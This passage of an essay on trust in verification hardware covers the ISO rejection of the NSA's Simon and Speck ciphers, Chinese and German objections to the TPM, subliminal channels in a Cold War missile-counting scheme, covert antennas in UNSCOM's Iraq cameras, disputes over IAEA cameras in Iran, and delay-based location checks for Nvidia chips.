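| February 2017 | 15 | 8 | 65% |
| August 2017 | 15 | 7 | 68% |
| February 2018 | 14 | 8 | 64% |

The first ballot failed by one vote, and 26 countries abstained. Many national bodies lack experts who can judge a cipher, so they abstain or approve by default. The opposition therefore depended on a few countries with their own cryptographers, much as Switzerland's protection against Crypto AG may have depended on its army's cryptologists.

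After the first defeat, the NSA agreed to drop every version with blocks smaller than 128 bits and produced a 22-page paper on the design. The critics complained that the paper's security section mostly cited other people's published attacks. The second ballot passed by a single vote, with Germany, Japan and Israel still opposed.

At a meeting in Berlin in October 2017, delegates asked the editors whether the NSA had known in 2013 of all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew of any others. The editors declined to answer either question. They had already said that they would not explain the design any further. With the dispute unresolved, the delegates agreed to hold a third ballot, which failed.

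The project ended in Wuhan in April 2018. Of the 16 countries present, eight voted to cancel, four voted for another ballot and four abstained. The parent committee later ratified the decision. The official justification was that the experts did not understand the ciphers' security well enough and that the designers had refused requests for more information. It included a disclaimer that the decision was not a judgement on the ciphers' security or quality.

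The NSA stressed this last point, and also that a solid majority had backed the proposal in every ballot. It put the effective threshold at 75 per cent, which none of the three ballots reached. Both descriptions of the result are fair, since most voting countries were willing to accept an NSA cipher five years after the Snowden disclosures and about a third were not.

### The ciphers remain unbroken

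A cipher's security margin is the share of its rounds that no known attack reaches. The NSA's paper put the margins at about 30 per cent on average and above 25 per cent in every case, and delegates checked this against the paper's other figures. For the smallest version of Simon, the statistical patterns that attackers exploit fade after 12 rounds. The designers "very conservatively" allowed 50 per cent more rounds for attacks that combine many patterns, which brings the total to 18. Adding one round at each end gives 20 of the cipher's 32 rounds, which leaves a margin of 37.5 per cent.

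The same calculation for the larger versions gave margins between 12.5 and 27.8 per cent. The NSA then lowered the 50 per cent figure to 25 per cent and explained that delegates had mistaken an upper limit for an estimate. Even the 20 rounds were too few for the smallest version, because by 2016 academics had described an attack on 23 rounds.

None of this amounts to a break of Simon or Speck. *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models attack ciphers, lists the best attacks known as of July 2026. They reach 23 of 32 rounds on the smallest version of Simon and 14 of 22 on the smallest version of Speck, and both are impractical. The best attack on AES, the widely trusted cipher that protects most internet traffic, reaches 7 of 10 rounds. By this rough measure, the smallest versions of Simon and Speck are about as far from being broken as AES, but the comparison does not cover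 the larger versions that ISO finally voted on.

Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, told Menn that he supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but admitted that "trust, particularly for U.S. government participants in standardization, is now non-existent". After the rejection, the NSA stated that it knew of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit either cipher. This answered one of the questions that its editors had declined to answer in Berlin. Delegates could not have checked the answer, but refusing to give it was bound to look worse than giving it.

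### Radio tags and telephones

Within months of the Wuhan vote, both ciphers were standardised by another ISO committee, SC 31, which deals with barcodes and similar identification technology. It published a standard for Simon on radio tags on 18 October (ISO, 2018) and one for Speck on 6 November (ISO, 2018). In its *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*, the NSA welcomed the standards as useful for military supply chains and asset tracking.

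New editions replaced both standards in March 2026. The editions for Speck (ISO (2026)) and Simon (ISO (2026)) allow 64-bit and 96-bit blocks, sizes the NSA had agreed to drop in the other committee. A foreign buyer could therefore be told truthfully both that ISO rejected the NSA's ciphers and that ISO recommends them. The same objections may have failed for the tag standards because tag makers had a practical need and few other ciphers would fit on a tag.

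Speck did worse in software. Google had worked on adding it to Linux to encrypt cheap Android phones, most of them for developing countries. In April 2018, Donenfeld (2018), in *crypto*, proposed removing it from Linux before anybody used it "by accident", citing the ISO rejection. Google gave up on Speck because of opposition to its NSA origin and developed an alternative called Adiantum, jake (2019) reported in *Adiantum* on the Linux news site LWN. Google could do this because it employs cryptographers who can design a replacement.

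### What a Trusted Platform Module does

The TPM is probably the closest thing in everyday use to a verification chip. It is a small chip, or part of a larger one, that holds cryptographic keys and never releases the private ones. It also records the software that a computer loads at startup.

Before each program runs, the program already running computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a single bit. The TPM joins each new fingerprint m to the value R in one of its registers and replaces R with the hash of the pair, H(R, m). Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so a malicious program that loads early leaves a trace it cannot erase. When a remote computer sends a fresh random number, the TPM signs the register's value together with that number. The remote computer can then compare the value with the one approved software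 would produce.

The TPM does not block anything, but an operating system or online service can refuse to work with a computer whose report does not meet its requirements. The German dispute described below was largely about who would decide when a computer could be refused.

The specification comes from the Trusted Computing Group, which Microsoft, Intel, Cisco, AMD, Hewlett-Packard and Wave Systems founded. All six are American companies.

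### China's own module

China regulated commercial encryption before the TPM existed. Its October 1999 rules, summarised by the law firm Han Kun, put the state in charge of imports and sales. That year a Chinese official named Wu suggested a way for American companies to satisfy both governments, according to FAS's *China*, a report on Chinese information security. They could remove the American encryption module from their software, allow a Chinese-made one in its place, and tell customers how to connect it.

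In 2007 China's encryption regulator, the Office of State Commercial Cryptography Administration, began to treat TPMs and smart cards as core encryption products. According to ECIPE, a trade-policy think tank in Brussels, foreign and foreign-invested companies could then no longer make or sell them in China. The regulator answers to both the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2019).

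That December, China issued specifications for its own equivalent, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM). The Chinese standard *GM/T 0012-2020* (2020) defines it as a hardware module that provides cryptographic operations and protected storage, which also describes a TPM. The main difference is that Chinese modules use Chinese algorithms, with SM2 for signatures, SM3 for fingerprints and SM4 for encryption. The regulator later published these algorithms, so foreign cryptographers can examine them as freely as Chinese cryptographers can examine AES.

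China's rules on selling encryption products were still strict in 2015. ICMC's *Introduction on the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China* (2015), a conference talk, explained that sellers needed a certificate for any product other than software whose core function was encryption, including TPMs, and that foreign encryption products could not get one. Some laptop makers therefore left the separate TPM out of the machines they sold in China.

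TPM 2.0 made a compromise possible. The earlier version was built around RSA for signatures and SHA-1 for fingerprints. Version 2.0 gives each algorithm an identifying number, including China's SM2, SM3 and SM4, and lets the chip's maker choose which ones to include. A Chinese company can therefore make a chip that follows the international commands but uses Chinese algorithms. When ISO approved the specification in June 2015, the Trusted Computing Group (2015) listed China and Russia among the 23 countries that had voted for it.

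Chinese firms now make such chips. Nationz supplies modules compatible with TPM 2.0, and kurtsh (2019) wrote on his blog that Microsoft's Surface computers ship with them in China. Lenovo's server manual *TPM adapter replacement (for Chinese Mainland only)* states that the built-in TPM is not supported for customers in mainland China, who can install either a TCM or a TPM on a separate card. The Hamburg thesis *Trusted Platform Module* notes that Windows 11 requires TPM 2.0, so TPMs have mattered more since Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025.

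This compromise works because whoever relies on the chip usually owns it. A Chinese bank that checks its own computers with a Nationz chip needs to trust only a Chinese supplier. Under an AI agreement, the United States would be the inspector, reading signed reports from a Chinese-made chip in a Chinese data centre. It would have no more reason to trust that chip than China has to trust an American one. Substitutable algorithms remove one of the host's objections, but they don't give the inspector a reason to trust the chip or show either side whether the rest of it is rigged.

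### Germany's objections to TPM 2.0

Germany, an American ally, came to distrust the TPM but did not ban it. The debate began long before Snowden's disclosures. In April 2003 the government answered opposition questions about the chip and about Palladium, Microsoft's planned security software, in the Bundestag's *Auswirkungen des „Trusted Platform Module“ und der Software „Palladium“*.

An internal economics ministry paper from early 2012 called the new version of the technology unacceptable for the federal administration and for operators of critical infrastructure, because they would lose full control of their computers. That November the interior ministry published a white paper demanding that owners have complete control of the trusted computing systems in their devices, as quoted by the free software campaign group FSFE (2012). *German government issues white paper on secure boot* (mkerrisk,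 2012) reports that the white paper also required makers to deliver devices with these systems switched off and to let owners switch them off later.

The dispute became public on 20 August 2013, two months after the first Snowden reports, when Patrick Beuth of ZEIT ONLINE, a German news site, reported on the internal papers he had obtained. ^rooker's forum post *Die Zeit about Windows8* preserves his original text. Beuth described three changes in TPM 2.0: the chip would be active from the first start, the owner could no longer switch it off completely, and the operating system would control it, which on a Windows computer meant Microsoft. The article opened by saying that government experts considered the technology a back door for the NSA.

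He also reported that German officials had tried to influence TPM 2.0 and been rebuffed, and that someone at one late meeting had said, "The NSA agrees," as translated in Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Warns on the Security Dangers of Windows 8*. Kirschner (2013) noted on a mailing list that Microsoft had obtained an injunction against the article. ZEIT ONLINE later published it with a milder headline and introduction.

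The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cyber security agency, replied the next day, and its statement was more careful than the headlines. In the text that Chris (2013) and others discussed on the same network of mailing lists, the BSI said it was not warning the public or the federal administration against Windows 8. It was concerned about Windows 8 on hardware with a TPM 2.0. It thought this combination might be an improvement for users who could not or did not want to manage their own security, but that it meant a loss of control and new risks for the government and critical infrastructure. *German Gov. CONFIRMS*, a post on the American blog Wolf Street, claimed in its headline that the government had told key bodies not to use the system, but the BSI statement it translated contains no such instruction.

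The BSI feared that an unintended error could leave the hardware and software permanently unusable, and that third parties could use the new mechanisms for sabotage. Microsoft told Reuters that PC makers could turn the TPM off, so customers could buy computers with it disabled (*Windows 8 PCs vulnerable to cyber threats, warns German agency*, 2013). That leaves the choice to the PC maker, but the BSI wanted the owner to have it.

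Germany is not on the Trusted Computing Group's list of countries that approved TPM 2.0 two years later, but it kept using Windows. In a later submission to parliament, the BSI answered questions about a study that had found the federal administration heavily dependent on Microsoft. The BSI also kept examining the chip, and its technical analysis *SiSyPHuS Win10* confirmed what officials had expected in 2012, that the operating system would take control. The analysis found that Windows 10 does not treat a TPM as trustworthy if another operating system has already taken ownership of it, and that users cannot enter their own owner password through the Windows settings.

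### Which reasons the documents support

The ISO case has the best evidence that past subversion contributed to a rejection. Delegates cited Dual EC and Snowden's papers in emails they wrote during the dispute. The NSA's behaviour at the meetings also contributed, and an agency with a clean record might have failed too if it had refused to explain its design. But the NSA's record made its refusal much harder to forgive. That record also explains why its main concession, dropping the weaker versions, did not win over Germany, Japan or Israel, whose doubts were about the designer.

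Commercial rivalry is a possible motive there, because Sony had designed CLEFIA, researchers in Germany had helped to design PRESENT, and a new cipher in the same standard would have competed with both. But the delegates do not mention this in any of the emails or comments that Menn describes, and Israel had no such stake.

The documents support control over algorithms as a motive for China's refusal and, somewhat less directly, the promotion of domestic industry. The encryption rules date from 1999 and the TPM restrictions from 2007, years before the Snowden reports. In a May 2008 cable later published by WikiLeaks, the US embassy wrote that China wanted to promote domestic standards, control sensitive technology and rely less on foreign suppliers. The diplomats had reason to stress protectionism because they were fighting the rules on behalf of American exporters, as did ECIPE, which favours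 free trade. China's licensing system excluded foreign companies even from making the chips inside China, which is consistent with protectionism but equally consistent with fear of foreign tampering.

Chinese officials may well have worried about American backdoors as early as the 1990s. China had avoided Crypto AG, reportedly out of suspicion, and the Baltimore Sun's 1995 investigation was public. But the Chinese documents relevant to the TPM are based on national control and do not cite any particular American operation. Later disclosures about the NSA made the policy easier to defend but could hardly have caused it, since it was already in force. The German ministries had also reached their conclusion about control before Snowden, and his documents mainly drew public attention to it.

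## Monitoring equipment in arms control that could spy or was used to spy

Monitoring equipment in arms control lets the other side check compliance, so a host that removes it may lose the agreement, whereas a state that distrusts a foreign cipher can usually find another. In 1978 an American researcher found that a planned Soviet-built device for counting American missiles could also have revealed their locations. In the 1990s, according to the Washington Post, American technicians hid antennas in a camera system that UN inspectors used in Iraq. In 2021 Iran suggested, without evidence, that saboteurs had used UN cameras to attack one of its factories.

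### A box for counting missiles

*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a method the United States considered around 1978 for letting the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. If the Soviets had known which silos were full, they could have targeted only those. Gustavus Simmons, of the US weapons engineering laboratory Sandia National Laboratories, was involved.

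ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells a longer version of his account. Trucks would travel constantly between the silos, some carrying a missile and some a dummy load. Each silo would have a sealed box containing missile-detecting sensors, a transmitter, a self-destruct mechanism and a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. When the Soviets queried a box, it would reply "missile" or "no missile", and the module would add a checksum, a string of digits calculated from the answer with a secret key. The checksum would show the Soviets that the answer came from their own module, and the Americans could not forge it. The Soviets would query every box and count the "missile" answers.

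The Americans were therefore the host, and the Soviets were the inspector and supplied the most important part. TRW, an American defence contractor, had developed the scheme with the NSA, and experts had approved it before it reached Sandia. Sandia was supposed to help only with the hardware, but Simmons found the flaw there.

He wrote the only first-hand account, partly from notes he no longer understood. ScienceBlogs also links the plan to a limit of 100 Minuteman missiles in SALT II, the 1979 arms treaty, but a reader of the blog correctly pointed out that the treaty had no such limit. This error does not affect the covert channel, because the mathematics works for any number of missiles.

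### How a signature can carry a silo's number

The Americans could read every answer that left a silo, so the module could not openly add its location to the message. But the checksum looked like random digits to anyone without the key. If the module had several valid checksums for the same answer, its choice between them could carry a hidden message. A choice between two checksums would carry one bit (a 0 or 1), and a choice among four would carry two bits. Ten bits allow 1,024 combinations, enough to give each of the 1,000 silos its own number. A module that could tell which silo it was in would therefore have needed only ten hidden bits per answer to give the Soviets a complete map.

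At first only a couple of bits could be hidden this way. Two bits would have narrowed each missile's possible locations from 1,000 silos to about 250.

Simmons's *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* shows that hiding bits in a checksum makes the checksum easier to forge. A random guess at an r-bit checksum has one chance in 2^r of being accepted. Hiding l bits requires the receiver to accept 2^l different checksums for each message, so a guess is 2^l times more likely to succeed. If ten bits of a 40-bit checksum carry a secret, the forger's odds improve from about one in a trillion to one in a billion. That loss of security would have fallen on the Soviets, who would hardly have noticed it. The paper also shows that, under reasonable conditions, detecting such a channel could be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it.

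Later signature methods made the trick easier, because the signer has to pick a random number for each signature anyway. Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* gives the example of ElGamal signatures, in which the recipient can recover the signer's random bits. The small numbers used above for Dual EC also work here. The remainders of powers of 5 on division by 23 repeat every 22 steps. With a private key of 3, the public key is 10, the remainder of 5^3.

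To sign the message 8, the module picks a secret number k, say 7. The first half of the signature is the remainder when 5^7 is divided by 23, which is 17. The second half is the number s for which 7 × s and 8 − 3 × 17 leave the same remainder when divided by 22. The second expression is −43, which is 1 more than a multiple of 22. So is 7 × 19, or 133, so s is 19. If the module picks k = 9 instead, the signature of the same message is 11 and 7.

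| Hidden number k | Signature of the message 8 | What the host can confirm | What someone with the private key can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 17, 19 | Valid | 7 |
| 9 | 11, 7 | Valid | 9 |

A host with the public key can confirm that both signatures are valid. Someone who also knows the private key can work out k from a signature, so the module can send a message by scrambling it to look random and using the result as k. By 1998 Simmons put the capacity of the most popular signature methods at potentially a couple of hundred bits per signature, enough to identify about twenty silos.

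To protect itself from spying, the host could insist on choosing k. However, as in the Dual EC case, knowing k would give the host the private key, which it could use to forge the reports.

The NSA accepted that the hidden channel worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice, according to ScienceBlogs. The NSA was partly right, since some signature methods allow only one valid signature for each message, so a module cannot hide information in its choice of signature. A module could still signal by delaying its answers or occasionally failing to reply, though at a much lower rate. The United States dropped the scheme because of its cost, so nobody found out whether the two sides could have agreed on a safe version.

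In 1983 Simmons published the general problem as a puzzle about two prisoners who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters only if he can read everything, and the prisoners insist on signing them because he might forge letters. They hide the plan in the signatures. In the missile case, the Americans were the warden, and the Soviet module and Moscow were the prisoners.

### Antennas in the UN's camera system in Iraq

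After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM's inspectors could arrive anywhere without notice and install monitoring equipment that they controlled remotely. In 1996 UNSCOM acquired equipment to send pictures from its cameras in Iraqi installations to its headquarters in Baghdad. American technicians installed and operated the equipment.

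On 2 March 1999 the Washington Post reported that these technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* summarises the findings, which the Post attributed to "knowledgeable U.S. officials". CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* adds that the newspaper also cited documents, and that the spying had lasted three years. The Post said UNSCOM had neither known of the operation nor benefited from it.

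The monitoring equipment was good cover for spying because it had a legitimate reason to be there. Iraq had reluctantly accepted the cameras, and a system that transmits pictures needs radio parts, so an Iraqi engineer who saw an antenna from outside would have had little reason to be suspicious.

This was the second disclosure in two months. In January the Post and the Boston Globe had reported that the United States was using UNSCOM's work to gather intelligence, and the Clinton administration confirmed that it had installed equipment to intercept the coded radio traffic of Iraq's security services. The United States could argue that this operation served the inspections, since the security services were helping to hide the weapons. The antennas, however, gathered information unrelated to banned weapons, and Springer stresses that UNSCOM did not know they were doing so.

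White House spokesman David Leavy acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said that everything it did was to support UNSCOM. He refused to comment on whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, UNSCOM chairman Richard Butler and his predecessor Rolf Ekeus all denied knowing of any such operation, which is consistent with the Post's claim that the Americans had deceived UNSCOM. The evidence for the antennas comes from unnamed officials and documents, supported by the government's admission of the related operation and its failure to deny the antenna operation.

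The inspectors had already left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, but the disclosures made it harder to send them back. The journal Arms Control Today wrote that the reports of January and February 1999 might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, and Russia called for UNSCOM to be abolished. The men who had run UNSCOM also feared that the charges would hamper efforts to verify later agreements.

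American spying cannot explain all of Iraq's earlier obstruction. One argument is that Saddam Hussein blocked inspectors mainly to protect his own life, because their search for hidden weapons led them to the guards and security services that kept him in power. If so, even honest inspections would have looked threatening to him. But what honest inspectors learned about those services would also have been valuable to the Americans, which made Saddam's fear harder to dismiss.

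### Changing the staff and keeping the intelligence

A UN panel that reported on 27 March 1999 wanted monitoring to be "if anything, more intrusive" than before, but recommended that UNSCOM employ inspectors directly wherever possible instead of borrowing experts from governments. It also stressed that monitoring should serve only to carry out Security Council resolutions. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, so the panel was unlikely to be hostile to the inspectors.

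In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC, whose staff were UN employees. This dealt with the divided loyalty of inspectors on loan from governments, but did less to address the risk of rigged equipment. If the Post was right, UNSCOM's own staff did not know what American technicians had put in the camera system. To find out, they would have needed their own engineers to take it apart, even if they had been UN employees.

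Iraq kept UNMOVIC out until November 2002, when it faced a threat of invasion. That threat explains Iraq's decision to let the inspectors in much better than the new staffing rules do.

Cutting inspectors off from intelligence agencies altogether would make verification less effective. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that the two need each other. Inspectors have the legitimacy to enter a site and settle an allegation, while intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity. He accepts that sharing creates risks for both, but considers it critical to effective verification and wants it to become more common. He notes that it had already become more common during the IAEA's investigation of Iran.

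His argument concerns agencies that give information to inspectors, whereas in the UNSCOM case an agency used the inspectors' equipment to collect information for itself. A rule could allow the first practice and forbid the second, but the host would have trouble checking that everyone obeyed it. Inspectors who receive useful tips from an agency also have a reason not to offend it by looking too closely at its technicians.

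### Iran and the cameras at Karaj

The IAEA had four cameras in a workshop in Karaj, Iran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. In February 2021 Iran stopped the additional inspections it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal but let the monitoring equipment keep running. The IAEA (2022) described a temporary understanding under which the data stayed in Iran, under seal. The agency would get the data if Iran returned to the deal.

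On 23 June 2021 an apparent act of sabotage damaged an Iranian workshop that the IAEA monitored with cameras. Iran blamed Israel and removed the cameras. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that one camera's data storage unit was missing when Iran let inspectors examine the cameras on 4 September. Iran said the sabotage had destroyed the records. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, doubted this and called the disappearance very strange.

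Iran then agreed to let inspectors service the monitoring equipment and replace its storage. They did so from 20 to 22 September at every site except Karaj, and on 26 September Iran turned them away from the Karaj workshop, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021). A month later, Iran explained in a letter that it was investigating whether "terrorists have used the agency cameras to launch an attack" on the site, as quoted in Davenport's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* (2021).

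Grossi said he "categorically rejects" the idea that the cameras had helped anyone attack the workshop. In December he called it absurd and said that nobody could tamper with the cameras. According to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021), he also said that the cameras could not send data to anyone outside once installed. Daily Sabah (2021) noted that Iran had offered no evidence.

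The accusation looks weak, because a camera that cannot transmit cannot help a saboteur during an attack, and the recordings had stayed in Iran since February. The dispute was also convenient for Iran. The Wall Street Journal reported in November that the workshop had restarted in August and had made parts for about 170 centrifuges while the IAEA had no working cameras there.

The claim that nobody can tamper with a camera reassures the inspector more than the host. A sealed, tamper-proof housing helps with equipment authentication because it stops Iran from altering the pictures. Iran was asking about equipment certification, meaning whether the camera did anything undeclared, and a sealed housing makes that harder to check.

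The agency seems to have recognised this, because it offered to let Iran inspect the cameras in the presence of its officials. Under an agreement the IAEA (2021) announced on 15 December, Iranian security and judicial officials would analyse a sample camera and its technical documents on 19 December, again with inspectors present. New cameras were installed at Karaj around the end of the month. But the agency made "a sample camera" available, and a sample that the supplier selects proves little about the four cameras installed. Iran would have learned more by choosing one at random from the batch awaiting installation.

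In June 2022, after the IAEA's board had censured Iran over traces of uranium at undeclared sites, Iran removed all the monitoring equipment installed under the 2015 deal, including the new cameras, which had been in place for about six months. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) says that the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran had made and will not be able to reconstruct the record.

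### Monitoring in Iran after the attacks of 2025 and 2026

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The strikes destroyed two buildings at the Karaj workshop. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. According to Iran Daily, the law also bans installing monitoring cameras.

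Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025) reports that the deputy chairman of the Iranian parliament's national security committee called the inspectors spies. It also reports that the newspaper Kayhan, which is close to the Supreme Leader, said the International Atomic Energy Agency was acting as the eyes of America and Israel.

In Cairo on 9 September 2025, Iran and the IAEA agreed on practical steps for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board passed another resolution on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In June the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the only declared facility its inspectors could visit was the nuclear power station at Bushehr. They returned there in September.

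In November 2026 Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026). The IAEA still cannot account for an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, which its guidelines say it should check every month. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and said there was no technical reason to keep inspectors out.

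In the latest exchange, Iran objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme and asked the agency to keep what it learns confidential. This complaint has little to do with hidden transmitters. Equipment that works exactly as declared would not remove Iran's concern, because an accurate report of where the nuclear material is could also help someone bomb it. This does not show that inspectors' data guided the strikes.

 

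The main sites were publicly known long before 2025, and nobody has published evidence that the attackers needed the agency's help to find them. The strikes hit seven declared facilities that held nuclear material and left 13 others untouched.

### Equipment that both sides can check

Arms-control engineers have worked on the narrower problem of hidden functions, mostly in devices that check whether nuclear warheads are genuine. These devices measure a warhead's radiation, but the measurement is secret. Electronics between the detector and the display, called an information barrier, therefore show the inspector only a red or green light. The inspector worries that the host has rigged the light, while the host's concern is that the electronics store or leak the measurement.

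Joint design solves part of this problem. From 2007 Britain and Norway built an information barrier together, and each could examine every part of it. MacArthur and colleagues wanted to ban black boxes, which would make joint design expensive because the ban would exclude most modern processors. Joint design also gives a cheating host a complete plan of the device it wants to defeat.

Random selection protects against tampering with copies of the agreed design. Suppose the two sides build ten copies and leave them with the host. The inspector picks one at random to use and two others to take home and dismantle. The inspector cannot take home the copy that has measured a warhead, because it might contain secret data. If dismantling always exposes a rigged copy, the host's chances of having a rigged copy used without being caught are as follows.

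| Copies the host rigs | Host is caught | Rigged copy is used and host is not caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 3 | 53% | 18% |
| 5 | 78% | 14% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

The host does best by rigging three copies, and even then it is three times as likely to be caught as to succeed. The same method also works when the inspector supplies the equipment and the host chooses which copies to open. If Iraq had been able to open a few randomly chosen UNSCOM transmitters, it might well have found the antennas.

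The table is accurate only if dismantling a device exposes the rigging. A weakness in the shared design is in every copy, so it doesn't matter which copy is taken apart. Crypto AG's customers had hundreds of machines to take apart, and most still could not recognise what was wrong with them.

Using an old processor makes it easier to rule out hidden functions in an inspection device. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype warhead-checking device built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Its designers had no reason to add a function that would falsify a warhead inspection decades later. Both sides can also buy old chips from dealers and collectors, which makes it hard for either government to plant a rigged batch.

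The chip is also small enough to inspect completely. Its roughly 3,500 transistors are visible through an ordinary optical microscope, and enthusiasts have reconstructed its whole circuit from photographs. Inspectors could feasibly compare a specimen with that circuit, which would expose a modern chip in an old package. They would still have to check the memory, detector, wiring and program, although the program would be short enough to read line by line.

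The drawback of old processors is that they are slow. The 6502 ran at about one million clock cycles a second, handled eight bits at a time and had no multiplication instruction, so a straightforward program does fewer than 10,000 multiplications a second. That is enough to sort gamma rays by energy and compare the result with a reference, especially if inspectors can wait a few minutes. It is far too slow to do the work of an AI chip, which performs more than a thousand trillion operations a second, so old processors could at most serve in a separate monitor beside the chip.

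## Nvidia's chips in China and the US push for location checks

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned the American company Nvidia to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and it had made the H20 for Chinese customers, with performance low enough to stay within US export limits. Neither the CAC nor anyone else has published technical evidence of a backdoor. The CAC pointed to American politicians' public calls for tracking functions in exported chips. For most of Crypto AG's history, governments that suspected the firm had much less basis for their suspicion.

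### The summons

Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the statement by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The CAC said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry "tracking and location" features, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were already mature. It therefore told Nvidia to explain the H20's risks and submit supporting documents, citing China's laws on cybersecurity, data security and personal information.

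It also mentioned serious security problems that had recently come to light in Nvidia's chips, though translations differ in how firmly they state this. The Geopolitechs version says the chips "have been exposed" as having such problems, while *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, says only that they "have been alleged to pose serious security risks".

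Neither version describes a test of an H20 or identifies a suspicious circuit or suspicious software. The remark about mature technology concerns what Nvidia could build, and does not show that it put a remote shutdown in any particular product. The CAC was also asking for something no supplier can fully provide, since a maker's documents cannot rule out hidden functions.

The CAC did not name its experts. One likely source is an article that Reuters published shortly before members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It described plans by Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former particle physicist who has designed chips, for rules to track exported chips and stop them from starting up without a proper licence. Foster said that much of the tracking technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. The two parts of his plan match the CAC's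 phrases "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown". If this was the source, the regulator took a proposal for future chips as a warning about a chip already on sale.

A summons does not count as a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the maximum fine for a company that ignored such risks at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. A formal cybersecurity review was the more serious threat. The CAC announced a review of Micron, an American maker of memory chips, on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop using Micron's products, and many other companies became wary of them.

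The summons came at an awkward time for both governments. The United States had stopped H20 shipments in April 2025 and agreed in June to let them resume. Ten days before the summons, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. In July the White House told officials in its AI Action Plan to explore location verification for advanced chips. On 29 July Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, worth about $3.6 billion, according to Asia Times, a Hong Kong news site. American and Chinese officials finished a round of trade talks in Sweden the same day.

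### How a chip can show where it is

Location checks based on signal timing use servers at known places, called landmarks. A landmark sends the chip a fresh random number, which the chip signs with its private key and returns. The landmark measures how long the reply took. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away.

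Errors in this estimate nearly always make the chip look farther away than it is, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delays, and the chip needs time to sign. A quick reply therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one shows very little about its location. A smuggler might put an ordinary computer beside the landmark to answer quickly, but without the chip's private key, that computer would have to forward the random number to the real chip and wait for the signature.

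If a cloud company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in Singapore, about 320 km away, gets a reply from one in 6 milliseconds, that chip must be within 600 km of Singapore. Sanya, on the Chinese island of Hainan, is about 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 20 milliseconds to answer through fibre. The operator can tell that the chip is not in China, but not which building it is in. Tim Fist, a former engineer cited by TechSpot, said the method gives a location at the country level.

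A determined smuggler could beat the timing check in two ways. One is to build a chain of radio relays, which would let the chip answer from farther away because radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond. A cautious inspector would therefore assume that a chip replying in 10 milliseconds could be up to 1,500 km from the landmark. The other way is to steal the chip's private key, so that a computer near the landmark can answer in its place.

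The CAIS Action Fund, an American group that lobbies for AI safety laws, wrote that working prototypes of location checks exist on Nvidia's H100 chips and that data-centre chips already report their temperature and power consumption. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, also cites demonstrations on H100s. Both sources support mandatory tracking, and a prototype on a cooperative owner's chips does little to show how well the method would work against smugglers.

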